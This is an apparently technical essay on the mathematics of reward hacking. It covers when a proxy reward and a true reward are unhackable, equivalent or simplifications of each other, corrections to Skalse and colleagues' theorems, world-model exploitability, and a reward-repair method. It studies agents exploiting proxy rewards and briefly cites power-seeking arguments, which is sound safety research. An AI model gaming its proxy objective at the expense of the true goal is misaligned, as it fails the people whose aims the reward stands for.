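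The two-state pair shows what goes wrong when rewards aren't equivalent. Let the open set be a small disc around the policy that picks each action with probability one half, which lies at (0.5, 0.5) in the kite. Policies 00 and 01 tie under the proxy. With δ = 0.1, their nearby versions are at (0.45, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.45), where the proxy return is 2.8 in both cases and the true returns are 2.35 and 2.4. Lines of equal proxy return are vertical, while lines of equal true return climb 3 units for each unit to the right. The two lines through the nearby version of 01 therefore cross there, leaving a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. The point (0.46, 0.5) is in this wedge, with a proxy return of 2.84 and a true return of 2.38, so it forms an inversion with the nearby version of 01.

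These two policies behave similarly. One leaves state 0 with probability 0.44 and state 1 with probability 0.52, and the other leaves each state with probability 0.45. The lines have the same slopes throughout the kite, so every policy that gives each action a positive probability has inversions arbitrarily close to it.

### A second proof from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a different proof, which works directly with action probabilities and uses gradients. The gradient of a return is the list of rates at which it changes as each free action probability increases. In the two-state environment, the free probabilities are p, the probability of leaving state 0, and q, the probability of leaving state 1. At p = q = 0.5, the gradient is (3, 1) for the proxy return and (2, 0) for the true return. Lowering p slightly reduces both returns, while raising q slightly increases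 the proxy return and, to first order, leaves the true return unchanged. Moving the policy from p = 0.51 and q = 0.45 to p = 0.49 and q = 0.55 raises the proxy return from 2.978 to 3.018 and lowers the true return from 2.519 to 2.479.

The general argument compares the gradients of J₁ and J₂ at a policy in the open set. If they don't lie along the same line, some direction raises J₁ at a rate of 1 and lowers J₂ at a rate of 1, because the two linear equations this requires can be solved together. Small steps forwards and backwards along that direction then give an inversion. If the gradients point in opposite directions, following the gradient of J₁ raises J₁ and lowers J₂, which also gives an inversion. So without an inversion, the gradients must point in the same direction wherever both are non-zero in the open set. The rest of the proof shows that the two rewards are then equivalent on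 the whole policy set.

It starts from the fact that return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. A function of this kind cannot be zero throughout an open region unless it is zero everywhere. The proof applies this to the quantity

|∇J₁|² |∇J₂|² − (∇J₁ · ∇J₂)²

which is zero exactly when the two gradients lie along one line. If it is zero on the open set, it is zero at every policy that gives each action a positive probability. The gradient of a non-trivial return is never zero at such a policy, because policies and visit counts determine each other smoothly there. The gradients therefore cannot switch from pointing in the same direction to pointing in opposite directions, since one of them would have to pass through zero on the way.

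The remaining step is to compare policies that are far apart. Policies with the same J₁ form a flat slice through the convex region of visit counts, so a path within the slice connects any two of them. J₂ stays constant along this path because its gradient is a multiple of the gradient of J₁. Policies that tie under J₁ therefore also tie under J₂, and when J₁ increases from one slice to the next, so does J₂. By continuity, the result also holds for policies that never take some actions.

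The gradient proof is longer, but it covers more than reward hacking. The paper developed it for agents that plan with a world model, which approximates the environment's transition probabilities. Two transition models are exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, they rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. Each policy has a separate set of visit counts under each model, so there is no single space in which to compare hyperplanes, but the gradient proof doesn't need one. It shows that on any policy set that contains an open set, two non-trivial transition models are either equivalent or exploitable. An agent with the right reward can therefore still prefer the worse of two policies if its world model is wrong.

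### Why linearity matters

Unhackable pairs are easy to find among functions that lack the structure of returns. ReLU and tanh, two functions common in neural networks, are an example. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, while tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If ReLU is higher at one number than at another, the first number is larger, so tanh is higher there too. The two functions therefore never rank two numbers in opposite orders. Neither is constant, and they aren't equivalent, because ReLU is 0 at both −2 and −1 while tanh is higher at −1 than at −2.

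The number line contains open sets, just as the space of policies does, so the size of the set alone doesn't rule out unhackable pairs. ReLU and tanh never rank two points in opposite orders, because ReLU is flat below zero and, like tanh, rises above it. A linear function that is flat in one region is flat everywhere.

ReLU and tanh can disagree again when the options are lotteries over numbers, ranked by expected value. A lottery that gives −3 or 3 with equal probability has an expected ReLU of 1.5 and an expected tanh of 0. The number 1 for certain has a ReLU of 1 and a tanh of 0.76, so ReLU ranks it below the lottery and tanh ranks it above. Expected value is linear in the probabilities for any function, and a stochastic policy is a kind of lottery over where the agent will spend its time.

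Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can move left, move right or stay still and whose reward depends on its position. The true reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a rougher version of it. At position B, the agent can either stay or make a random move that leads to A or C with equal probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rewards at A, B and C are 1, 3 and 9 and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks two positions in the opposite order to the true reward. But the random move leads to an expected true reward of 5, compared with 3 for staying, and an expected proxy reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for staying. The true reward therefore favors moving and the proxy favors staying. This happens because the proxy treats B and C as equally good, which would be harmless if the agent only had to choose between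 positions but matters when it has to weigh a chance of C against a chance of A.

### What an equivalent proxy may still change

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an equivalent proxy can differ from the true reward only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. Adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

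These changes can make a reward look quite different. In the two-state environment, suppose that a designer gives a reward of 3 for moving from state 0 to state 1, −1 for moving back, and 0 for staying. Under this proxy, (0, 3, −1, 0), the policies 00, 01, 11 and 10 have returns of −0.5, 0, 1.5 and 2. Each is 1.5 below the return under the true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5). The same shift holds for every stochastic policy, so the two rewards are equivalent although they share only their first entry.

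Redistribution over successor states applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 in the first and 0 in the second has the same effect on returns as a reward of 1 in both. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value. Unlike scaling and shaping, redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. If the probabilities in the real environment are 0.9 for the first state and 0.1 for the second, the first reward averages 1.8 and the other still averages 1. A proxy that is equivalent to the true reward in a simulator may therefore be hackable outside it. Changing the starting distribution causes no such problem, because two rewards that rank policies the same way for one starting distribution do so for every other.

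The proxy can differ from the true reward only by potential shaping and scaling. A reward on states and actions consists of |S||A| numbers. Potential shaping leaves |S| of them free and scaling leaves one more, so the proxy must match the remaining |S|(|A| − 1) − 1 exactly. With 100 states and 5 actions, 101 of the 500 numbers are free and 399 must match. In the two-state environment, the only number that must match is the slope of the lines of equal return, and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) has the wrong slope.

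A small numerical error does not by itself make a proxy safe. Multiplying a non-trivial reward by a small enough positive number gives a reward that is arbitrarily close to its own negative, entry by entry, yet the two order all policies in opposite ways. Conversely, a reward and a thousand times that reward are far apart but order all policies the same way.

### A common misstatement

Accounts of the theorem often omit the case where the two rewards are equivalent. Skalse and colleagues omit it in their abstract, where they write that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The theorem and its corollary, in the body of the paper, include the equivalent case, as does the restatement in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) omit it in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, where they write that a proxy is unhackable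 "if and only if" one of the two rewards is constant. They conclude that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy.

A simple counterexample is a non-trivial reward paired with itself. No change of policy can both raise and lower the same return, so the pair is unhackable, yet neither reward is constant. "Constant" is also too narrow for the case where one reward is trivial, since a trivial reward need not be constant.

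The omission changes what the theorem implies for a designer. If one reward had to be constant, no useful proxy could be safe in this sense, and even an exact copy of the true reward would be hackable. Under the correct theorem, a useful proxy can be safe, but only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Writing such a proxy is difficult because of how much the designer has to know.

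### What follows for the design of rewards

The argument that only a fully faithful proxy is safe combines the theorem with the assumption that designers can't predict which policies training will visit. Neural networks that output action probabilities normally give every action some chance. If such a network can also represent every small variation of its current policy, training moves through an open set of policies. On an open set, any non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward allows some policy change that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

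Skalse and colleagues apply this to the question of what a reward function is for. Some researchers see it as a way to specify a single task, while others think it should encode broad human values. A reward for a narrow task is a proxy for one that encodes broad values, and by the theorem such a pair is always hackable. Suppose a robot's reward counts only clean rooms, while its owner also cares about her vases. Two policies that clean equally well get the same reward from the robot's function even if one of them breaks a vase, but the owner's function gives that one a lower reward. By the mixing argument, the vase-breaking policy can be made slightly more likely to clean the room, so that it scores higher under the robot's reward and still lower under the owner's. A reward function must therefore encode broad values or risk behaviour that goes against them, and Skalse and colleagues think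 that encoding them may be intractable.

Skalse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned rewards. Reward modelling trains a program to predict human judgements, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. Both methods yield approximations that will almost certainly fail to order all policies exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that such rewards are best seen as aids to learning a policy, "rather than specifications that should be optimized". They recommend training the policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. On this view, the evidence for safety comes from testing the finished policy. They acknowledge the main argument for learned rewards, that they let agents exceed human performance and cope with new situations.

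How much an inversion matters depends partly on what an agent does when it finds one. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. They also cite Nick Bostrom and others, who argue that this tendency makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic, but they note that nobody had yet established that argument rigorously. Theorem 1 doesn't establish it either, because it proves that inversions exist without bounding the loss in true return.

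Skalse and colleagues also suggest methods that don't rely on maximising a reward. In imitation learning, the agent copies demonstrations. Constrained reinforcement learning still maximises a reward, but under limits on other quantities, such as the expected number of accidents. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a human, might take, rather than searching for the single best action. Incentive management studies which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence, so that designers can remove harmful incentives. Skalse and colleagues warn against strong conclusions, because their definition may be too strict and an inversion is far from guaranteed to be exploited by an agent. They conclude that designers who still optimise proxies need to limit the set of possible policies or limit the optimisation to prevent reward hacking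 in practice.

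## The case for limiting the set of policies

Theorem 1 does not apply if the designer restricts the agent to finitely many policies, because a finite set contains no open set. The set might be all deterministic policies, or a short list of trained candidates from which an engineer picks one.

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises the example of the cleaning robot that never acts at random. According to the theorem, for every environment, every true reward and every finite policy set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with the true reward but not equivalent to it. The theorem is false as printed, but it becomes true with one extra condition, and most of the proof still works.

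### Turning a reward into its opposite

Let R be the true reward. If R is trivial on the policy set, any non-trivial proxy works. Otherwise, the proof gradually changes R into −R, which reverses every strict preference, along a path that never passes through a trivial reward. Returns change continuously along the path, so a strict preference cannot reverse without first becoming a tie. Since the set has finitely many pairs of policies, there is a first point at which one of R's strict preferences becomes a tie. The reward at that point is the proxy.

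The proxy is unhackable with R because none of R's strict preferences has reversed yet. It is not equivalent to R because at least one of them has become a tie, and it is non-trivial because the path avoids trivial rewards. Some of R's ties may have become strict preferences along the path, but that does not reverse any of R's preferences.

A three-armed bandit is an environment in which the agent makes a single choice among three options, called arms. It has three deterministic policies, and the return of each is the reward of its arm. Let the true reward be (1, 2, 3). The straight path from there to (−1, −2, −3) passes through (0, 0, 0), which is trivial because it gives every policy the same return. A path that avoids trivial rewards first lowers the reward of arm 2 from 2 to 0, which gives (1, 0, 3), and then goes straight to (−1, −2, −3). Arm 3 stays above arm 1 on the first leg, and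 arm 1 stays exactly 1 above arm 2 on the second.

The first tie comes on the first leg, at (1, 1, 3). This proxy gives arms 1 and 2 the same reward and, like the true reward, ranks arm 3 highest. Going any further along the path inverts the order of arms 1 and 2. Under (1, 0.9, 3), for example, switching from arm 2 to arm 1 raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

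Over all stochastic policies, any drop in the reward of arm 2 below 2, however small, creates an inversion between arm 2 and some mixture of arms 1 and 3.

### The missing condition

The theorem fails when there are only two policies, even if their visit counts differ, which is all the theorem requires. Suppose the true reward ranks the first policy above the second. Every proxy then either has the same ranking and is equivalent, has the opposite ranking and is hackable, or ties the two policies and is trivial.

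Adding policies does not always allow a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or trivial. Suppose a two-armed bandit has three policies, which choose arm 2 with probability 0, 0.5 and 1. If the arms' rewards are a and b, the policies' returns are a, (a + b)/2 and b. These rise in that order if b is greater than a, fall if b is smaller, and are all equal if a = b, so again every proxy is equivalent, hackable or trivial.

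*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the same holds whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. Return is linear along the line, so a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or give them all equal return. In the two-state environment, for example, the policies that always stay in state 0 lie on one edge of the kite, between policies 01 and 00, and Theorem 2 fails for any finite selection of them.

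The proof miscounts dimensions. The path from R to −R must avoid the trivial rewards, which is possible unless they form a barrier. In a space of n dimensions, a flat barrier needs n − 1 dimensions, just as a line divides a plane. Skalse and colleagues argue that if the policies' visit counts include d linearly independent vectors, the trivial rewards fill at most |S||A| − d dimensions. Since d is at least 2 whenever two policies have different visit counts, the trivial rewards would always have too few dimensions to block the path.

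The printed count is one dimension too low, because a trivial reward can give all policies any common return, not just zero. For two policies, the trivial rewards therefore fill |S||A| − 1 dimensions, just enough to divide the space of rewards in two. In the two-armed bandit, the rewards (a, b) form a plane, and the trivial rewards are the line a = b. The rewards (1, 2) and (−1, −2) lie on opposite sides of this line, so every path between them has to cross it. By the printed count, only the point (0, 0) would be trivial, and a path could go around it.

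The 2026 paper corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts not be collinear (all on one line). The set then contains three policies whose visit counts form a triangle. A trivial reward must give all three the same return, which imposes two independent equations and leaves at most |S||A| − 2 dimensions. That is too few for a barrier, and the rest of the original proof holds unchanged. In the three-armed bandit, the trivial rewards form a line in three-dimensional space, and the detour through (1, 0, 3) goes around it. Equivalently, the affine dimension of the visit counts, which is the number of independent directions in which they differ from one another, must be at least 2.

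The paper describes the correction as minor and the new condition as easy to satisfy in practice. This is clearly right for the set of all deterministic policies. Their visit counts differ in |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions, so the condition fails only in an environment with one state and two actions. But the condition does restrict short lists of policies, especially a comparison between one new policy and one old one.

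### How much a finite set helps

Joar Skalse, first author of the 2022 paper, later wrote that the result is unlikely to be very helpful in practice. His reason is that unhackable pairs arise on a finite set essentially because slightly perturbing a reward gives another that is almost the same on that set. His thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines unhackability over all policies instead of finite sets. It concludes that the notion then "effectively collapses" to the two rewards ordering policies the same way, and turns to other ways of comparing rewards.

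The three-armed bandit shows when the perturbation has to be small. Suppose the agent can randomise, but only with probabilities that are multiples of a fixed step. A non-trivial proxy that doesn't rank arm 3 above arm 1 is hackable. Any other non-trivial proxy can be shifted and rescaled to give arm 1 a reward of 1 and arm 3 a reward of 3, without changing how it ranks policies. These proxies then differ only in the reward they give arm 2, whose true reward is 2.

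| Step between probabilities | Number of policies | Rewards for arm 2 that keep the proxy unhackable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no randomness) | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 1.667 to 2.333 |
| 1/10 | 66 | 1.889 to 2.111 |
| 1/100 | 5,151 | 1.990 to 2.010 |
| none (all stochastic policies) | infinite | 2 only |

With probabilities in steps of 1/10, for example, one policy picks arm 2 with probability 0.9 and arm 1 otherwise, for a true return of 1.9. Another picks arm 3 with probability 0.4 and arm 1 otherwise, for a return of 1.8 under both the true and proxy rewards. The proxy must not rank the second policy above the first, so its reward for arm 2 has to be at least 1.7/0.9, or about 1.889.

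Skalse's description therefore applies to large, finely spaced policy sets, where an unhackable proxy must be nearly identical to the true reward, but not to the three deterministic policies, for which the reward of arm 2 can be anywhere from 1 to 3.

Only the two end points of that range, 1 and 3, are relevant to Theorem 2, because they give unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward. Any value strictly between them gives a proxy that is equivalent on the three arms. More generally, if the true reward has no ties on a finite set, an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it must contain an exact tie. A reward learned from noisy data will almost never contain one by accident. For learned rewards, the main benefit of a finite set is that equivalence becomes much easier to achieve, because a proxy only has to put the listed policies in the right order.

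The same holds in the two-state environment, where the true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5) has lines of equal return with slope 3. Over all stochastic policies, an equivalent proxy's lines must also have slope 3. Over the four deterministic policies, any slope above 2 gives the same order. At a slope of 2, policies 11 and 10 tie. Policies 00 and 01 tie when the lines are vertical, as they are for the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1).

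A designer who writes a reward by hand can deliberately give many policies the same value. Suppose a bandit has 100 arms with true rewards from 1 to 100, and the proxy gives 1 to arms 51 to 100 and 0 to the others. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, because the proxy only prefers arms in the upper half to arms in the lower half, which have lower true rewards. The proxy ties 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs of arms, so it is not a small perturbation of the true reward. To write it, the designer only needs to know which arms are good enough.

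One drawback of broad ties is that the agent can drift at random among policies that the proxy rewards equally. Skalse's thesis describes this as much less concerning than an incentive to do worse, but in the bandit the drift can lose up to 49 points. Broad ties are therefore suitable only when the designer can accept the worst policy in each tied group.

The other drawback appears once the agent can randomise. A policy that picks arm 51 with probability 0.01 and arm 1 otherwise has a proxy return of 0.01 and a true return of 1.5. Always picking arm 50 has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 50. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although its true return is 48.5 lower. Merging more policies saves the designer more work, but it makes larger inversions possible if the restriction to deterministic policies fails.

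The restriction holds in practice if the designer compares only policies in the restricted set. Many training methods use stochastic policies throughout, but the guarantee concerns only the starting policy and the final one. An engineer could train a stochastic policy and then deploy a version that always takes the most probable action. If this version replaces another deterministic policy and has a higher proxy return, a proxy that is unhackable over the deterministic policies guarantees that the true return hasn't fallen. The engineer has to measure the proxy return of the deterministic version itself, since removing the randomness can change it.

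Theorem 2 also does not help a designer find the proxy. Its proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so a designer who could follow it would already have the reward that the proxy is supposed to replace. The theorem is more useful to someone who knows the true reward and wants a simpler one.

### A guarantee for two policies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies a finite-set guarantee. Its method starts with a handwritten proxy and a reference policy, for example one that imitates human decisions. It trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between runs of that policy and runs of the reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. It then retrains on the corrected proxy and repeats the process.

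They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as that of the reference policy. The corrected proxy and the true reward are therefore unhackable relative to the set containing only these two policies. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors, that they cover every pair of runs the two policies can produce, and that training finds the best policy for the corrected proxy.

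Two policies are always collinear, so the corrected proxy can't be one of the lossy but safe proxies of Theorem 2. Either the two rewards rank the two policies the same way, or at least one reward assigns them equal value. The designer is guaranteed that the trained policy is no worse than the reference. This guarantee is modest, but it is useful if the reference policy is already acceptable, and the designer doesn't need to know how the true reward ranks any other policies.

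Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. The simulated preferences were noisy, so the tests didn't meet the assumptions of the proof, but the trained policies still beat the reference policy in all four simulations. The researchers then trained policies on the corrected rewards for longer than the method had. Performance held up or improved in the pandemic and traffic simulations, but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation. The guarantee applies to only two policies, and further training may reach others.

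### No counterpart for world models

The existence result in Theorem 2 does not carry over to imperfect world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example of a finite, non-collinear policy set for which every unexploitable pair of transition models is equivalent.

The environment has two states and two actions, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. The agent earns 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1, and nothing otherwise. The policy set contains 00, 01 and 10, where the two digits give the actions taken in states 0 and 1. Whatever the transition probabilities, policy 01 earns 1 at every step and policy 10 earns nothing. Policy 00 earns 1 in state 0 and nothing in state 1. Because the agent may start in either state, the return of policy 00 is always strictly between those of the other two. With a discount factor of 0.5, the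 return is 2 for policy 01, 0 for policy 10, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for policy 00, depending on the transition probabilities.

The three policies therefore have the same order under every transition model, so every pair of models is equivalent. The visit counts are never collinear, so the condition that repairs Theorem 2 makes no difference here.

In this example, no error in the agent's model can mislead it about these three policies. But the proof used for rewards does not carry over to transition probabilities. That proof depends on −R, which reverses every strict preference, so a path from R to −R must produce a tie. Transition probabilities have no such opposite, and in the counterexample no choice of them reverses or ties any of the three preferences. The paper gives no simple condition for when a finite policy set is safe from exploitation, and it questions whether one exists.

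## Simplification: when a reward can safely lose detail

The unhackable proxy that Theorem 2 guarantees can tie policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it can also rank differently policies that the true reward ties. A designer who simplifies a reward wants to drop distinctions without adding new ones. ReLU simplifies tanh in this sense, because it gives all negative inputs the same value and otherwise keeps tanh's ordering. In a later summary of the 2022 paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse describes the hope that such "simplified" proxies could be safe to optimise without covering everything people care about.

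Skalse and colleagues make the idea precise in their Definition 2. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on a policy set Π if every two policies π and π′ in Π satisfy

if J₁(π) < J₁(π′), then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′)

if J₁(π) = J₁(π′), then J₂(π) = J₂(π′)

and R₂ ties at least one pair of policies that R₁ does not tie. R₁ is then a refinement of R₂. If R₂ is trivial, it is a trivial simplification, which every non-trivial reward has.

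If we group policies that have equal return under the original reward and order the groups from worst to best, a simplification merges neighbouring groups. It never splits a group or changes the order.

The cleaning robot that never acts at random shows how simplification differs from unhackability. With true reward (1, 1.5, 2), all eight sets of rooms have different returns. The proxy (1, 1, 1) merges them into four groups by number of clean rooms, so it is a simplification. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable with the true reward (1, 1, 1) but does not simplify it, because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen. If the true reward has no ties, every unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial is a simplification.

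### What a simplification guarantees

If a proxy is a simplification of the true reward, any change of policy that raises the proxy return must also raise the true return. If the true return stayed the same, the proxy return would stay the same too, by the second condition, and if the true return fell, the proxy return could not rise, by the first. An unhackable proxy that is not a simplification may allow the proxy return to rise while the true return stays the same.

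A simplification can still leave an agent short of the best true return if it merges the best group of policies with the one below it. If a proxy instead refines the true reward, its best policy is always a best policy under the true reward. However, some changes that raise its return bring no true gain, which cannot happen with a simplification. Both kinds of proxy are unhackable, but the definition of simplification distinguishes them.

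A simplification of a simplification of R is also a simplification of R, because merging neighbouring groups twice is still merging neighbouring groups. Unhackability lacks this property, as the chain from (1, 1, 1) through (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) showed. Both steps in that chain break a tie, so neither is a simplification. A designer who checks that every step is a simplification does not need to compare the final proxy with the true reward.

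Any two simplifications A and B of the same reward R are unhackable with respect to each other. A policy change that raises the return under A also raises it under R, so the return under B cannot fall. For example, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both simplify the reward (3, 2, 1.5), so they are unhackable although neither simplifies the other.

Two refinements of the same reward may be hackable with each other. Skalse and colleagues note that every non-trivial reward refines the trivial reward, including pairs that are hackable. The same can happen when the starting reward is non-trivial. Both (3, 2, 1.5) and (2, 3, 1.5) refine (1, 1, 0), but one ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the other does the reverse. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is therefore safe for two owners who disagree about which room matters more, because it gives both rooms the same reward.

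### A test for simplifications

Theorem 1 rules out non-trivial simplifications on any policy set that contains an open set, because a simplification is unhackable but not equivalent. On a finite set, some rewards have non-trivial simplifications and others don't. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a procedure for telling them apart. In corrected form, it has four steps:

1. Put policies with the same true return into the same group.
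2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every other policy in the group.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, taking the groups together. Call this number z.
4. Find the affine dimension D of the policy set, which is the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of all its policies differ.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when z ≤ D − 2.

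The differences matter because return is linear in visit counts. Two policies tie under a reward exactly when the inner product of the reward with the difference between their visit counts is zero. Each tie in the true reward therefore imposes one linear equation on any simplification. Ties with the same difference impose the same equation, so they count only once. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that an agent can go around in several equally good ways. Many policies may have to pass the obstacle before doing different things that earn different returns. The choice of route then creates ties in many groups, but they all involve the same differences in visit counts.

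The condition has a short derivation. The order of the policies under a reward depends only on the reward's inner products with the differences between the policies' visit counts. These differences span D dimensions, so D numbers determine the order, and the reward is trivial exactly when all D numbers are zero. A reward that keeps every tie of the true reward must satisfy z independent equations, which leaves D − z numbers free.

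- If D − z = 0, the true reward is itself trivial and there is nothing to simplify.
- If D − z = 1, the only rewards that keep all the ties behave like multiples of the true reward. Positive multiples are equivalent to it, negative multiples reverse every preference, and the zero multiple is trivial.
- If D − z is 2 or more, there is room for a path from the true reward to its negative that keeps all the ties and goes around zero. As in the proof of Theorem 2, the first new tie along the path gives the proxy, which in this case is a non-trivial simplification.

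### Why the printed condition fails

The printed theorem has the same form, but it replaces D with the number of linearly independent vectors among the visit counts, which is always D + 1. Every policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so they lie on a flat surface that misses the origin, and they therefore span one more dimension than the differences between them. For example, the two arms of a bandit have visit counts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are two independent vectors that differ in only one direction.

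The printed condition therefore amounts to z ≤ D − 1, which every non-trivial reward meets. Taken literally, the theorem would imply that every non-trivial reward on a finite policy set has a non-trivial simplification.

A three-armed bandit with true reward (1, 1, 2) is a counterexample to the printed condition. Arms 1 and 2 form one group and arm 3 another. The only difference within a group is (−1, 1, 0), so z = 1. The three visit counts are linearly independent, so the printed condition becomes 1 ≤ 3 − 2, which holds and implies that a non-trivial simplification exists. But a simplification must keep arms 1 and 2 tied and add another tie. The only tie left to add is with arm 3, which makes all three arms equal and the reward trivial. With D = 2, the corrected condition becomes 1 ≤ 0, which correctly rules out a non-trivial simplification.

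The table compares the two conditions in five cases. All the policies in it are deterministic.

| Environment and true reward | z | D | Printed condition, z ≤ D − 1 | Corrected condition, z ≤ D − 2 | A non-trivial simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | met | not met | none |
| Three arms, (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 2 | met | met | (1, 1, 3) |
| Three arms, (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | met | not met | none |
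| Four arms, (1, 1, 2, 3) | 1 | 3 | met | met | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Two states, (0, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 | met | not met | none |

The proof contains the same mistake as the proof of Theorem 2. It treats a reward as trivial only if its vector is zero. This is true of the D numbers that determine the order but false in the larger space of D + 1 dimensions. If D stands for the affine dimension from the start, the rest of the proof works as written.

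Skalse and colleagues also suggest that a less diverse policy set leaves more room for simplification, because the order of its policies imposes fewer constraints on the reward. This does not always hold. The bandit reward (1, 1, 2) has no non-trivial simplification, but adding a fourth arm with a reward of 3 makes one possible, because D rises to 3 while z stays at 1.

According to Corollary 3, a non-trivial simplification exists if a finite set has at least two policies and no two of them have the same return. This fails for the same reason. With exactly two policies, the only possible tie makes the proxy trivial. The corollary also fails with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one line, the case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* excludes from Theorem 2. If D is at least 2, the corollary is true, because a reward without ties has z = 0 and so meets the corrected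 condition.

Requiring D to be at least 2 is not enough to repair Theorem 3. The three-armed bandit meets this requirement because its visit counts do not lie on one line, but the printed condition still gives the wrong answer for the reward (1, 1, 2).

### Every ordering in the two-state environment

The two-state environment is small enough to find every ordering of its four deterministic policies by hand. The visit counts of policies 00 and 11 have the same average as three quarters of those of 01 plus one quarter of those of 10. Returns therefore satisfy

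J(00) + J(11) = 1.5 J(01) + 0.5 J(10)

Suppose that 11 has a higher return than 00. Adding a constant to the returns or multiplying them by a positive number does not change their order, so we can set J(00) = 0 and J(11) = 1. If t is the return of 01, the equation gives

J(10) = 2 − 3t

So a single number t determines the whole order. Every value of t is possible, because the reward (0, 2 − 2t, −2t, 0) produces these returns, each lowered by t. This reward gives the agent 2 − 2t for leaving state 0 and −2t for leaving state 1.

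As t increases, the return of 01 rises and the return of 10 falls three times as fast. The order of the policies changes whenever one of these returns passes that of another policy.

| t | Order, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| below 0 | 01 < 00 < 11 < 10 |
| 0 | 00 = 01 < 11 < 10 |
| 0 to 1/3 | 00 < 01 < 11 < 10 |
| 1/3 | 00 < 01 < 10 = 11 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 00 < 01 < 10 < 11 |
| 1/2 | 00 < 01 = 10 < 11 |
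| 1/2 to 2/3 | 00 < 10 < 01 < 11 |
| 2/3 | 00 = 10 < 01 < 11 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 10 < 00 < 01 < 11 |
| 1 | 10 < 00 < 01 = 11 |
| above 1 | 10 < 00 < 11 < 01 |

Rewards on states and actions can produce six strict orderings with 11 above 00. Negating the reward reverses each of them, which gives six more with 00 above 11. No such reward can produce the other 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings.

The remaining case is a tie between 00 and 11. If both returns are 0 and the return of 01 is s, the return of 10 is −3s. This gives the order 10 < 00 = 11 < 01 if s is positive and the reverse if s is negative. These two orders connect the ends of the table to the reversed orderings, so the 12 strict orderings form a ring with one tied ordering between each pair of neighbours. The simplifications of a strict ordering are the tied orderings on either side of it and the trivial one.

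No reward ties exactly three policies. When 00 and 11 have different returns, a three-way tie would have to include both 01 and 10, which are equal only at t = 1/2. Their return is then 0.5, which lies between the returns of 00 and 11. When 00 and 11 tie, a third policy ties with them only if s = 0, and then all four tie. The tied orderings therefore have no non-trivial simplifications, which agrees with the corrected condition.

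Skalse and colleagues ran the same enumeration by computer. They fixed 11 above 00, which leaves 12 strict orderings, and their program found rewards for six of them. It also found the tied orderings that simplify these six, namely the five in the table and the two with 00 = 11. The hand calculation agrees with all of these results. The main text of their paper can be read as saying that only one pair of policies can be tied in each strict ordering, but its appendix lists two non-trivial simplifications for each. The program's output also contradicts Theorem 3 as printed. The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) meets the printed condition, but the program found that any further tie makes the reward trivial.

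The true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5) from the earlier example has t = 1/4, which is in the range from 0 to 1/3. Its non-trivial simplifications are at the two ends of that range: the familiar proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) at t = 0, and a proxy such as (0, 4, −2, 0) at t = 1/3. A designer might also want to ignore the difference between policies 01 and 11, which are neighbours in this ordering. But they tie only at t = 1, where policy 10 ranks last instead of first, so that proxy is hackable.

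Now suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 1). It has no non-trivial simplification, but it is still unhackable with the proxy (0, 4, −2, 0), which breaks the tie between 00 and 01 and makes 11 and 10 tie, without reversing any strict preference. Simplification is therefore a more demanding condition than unhackability, as Skalse and colleagues observe.

### The geometry behind the count

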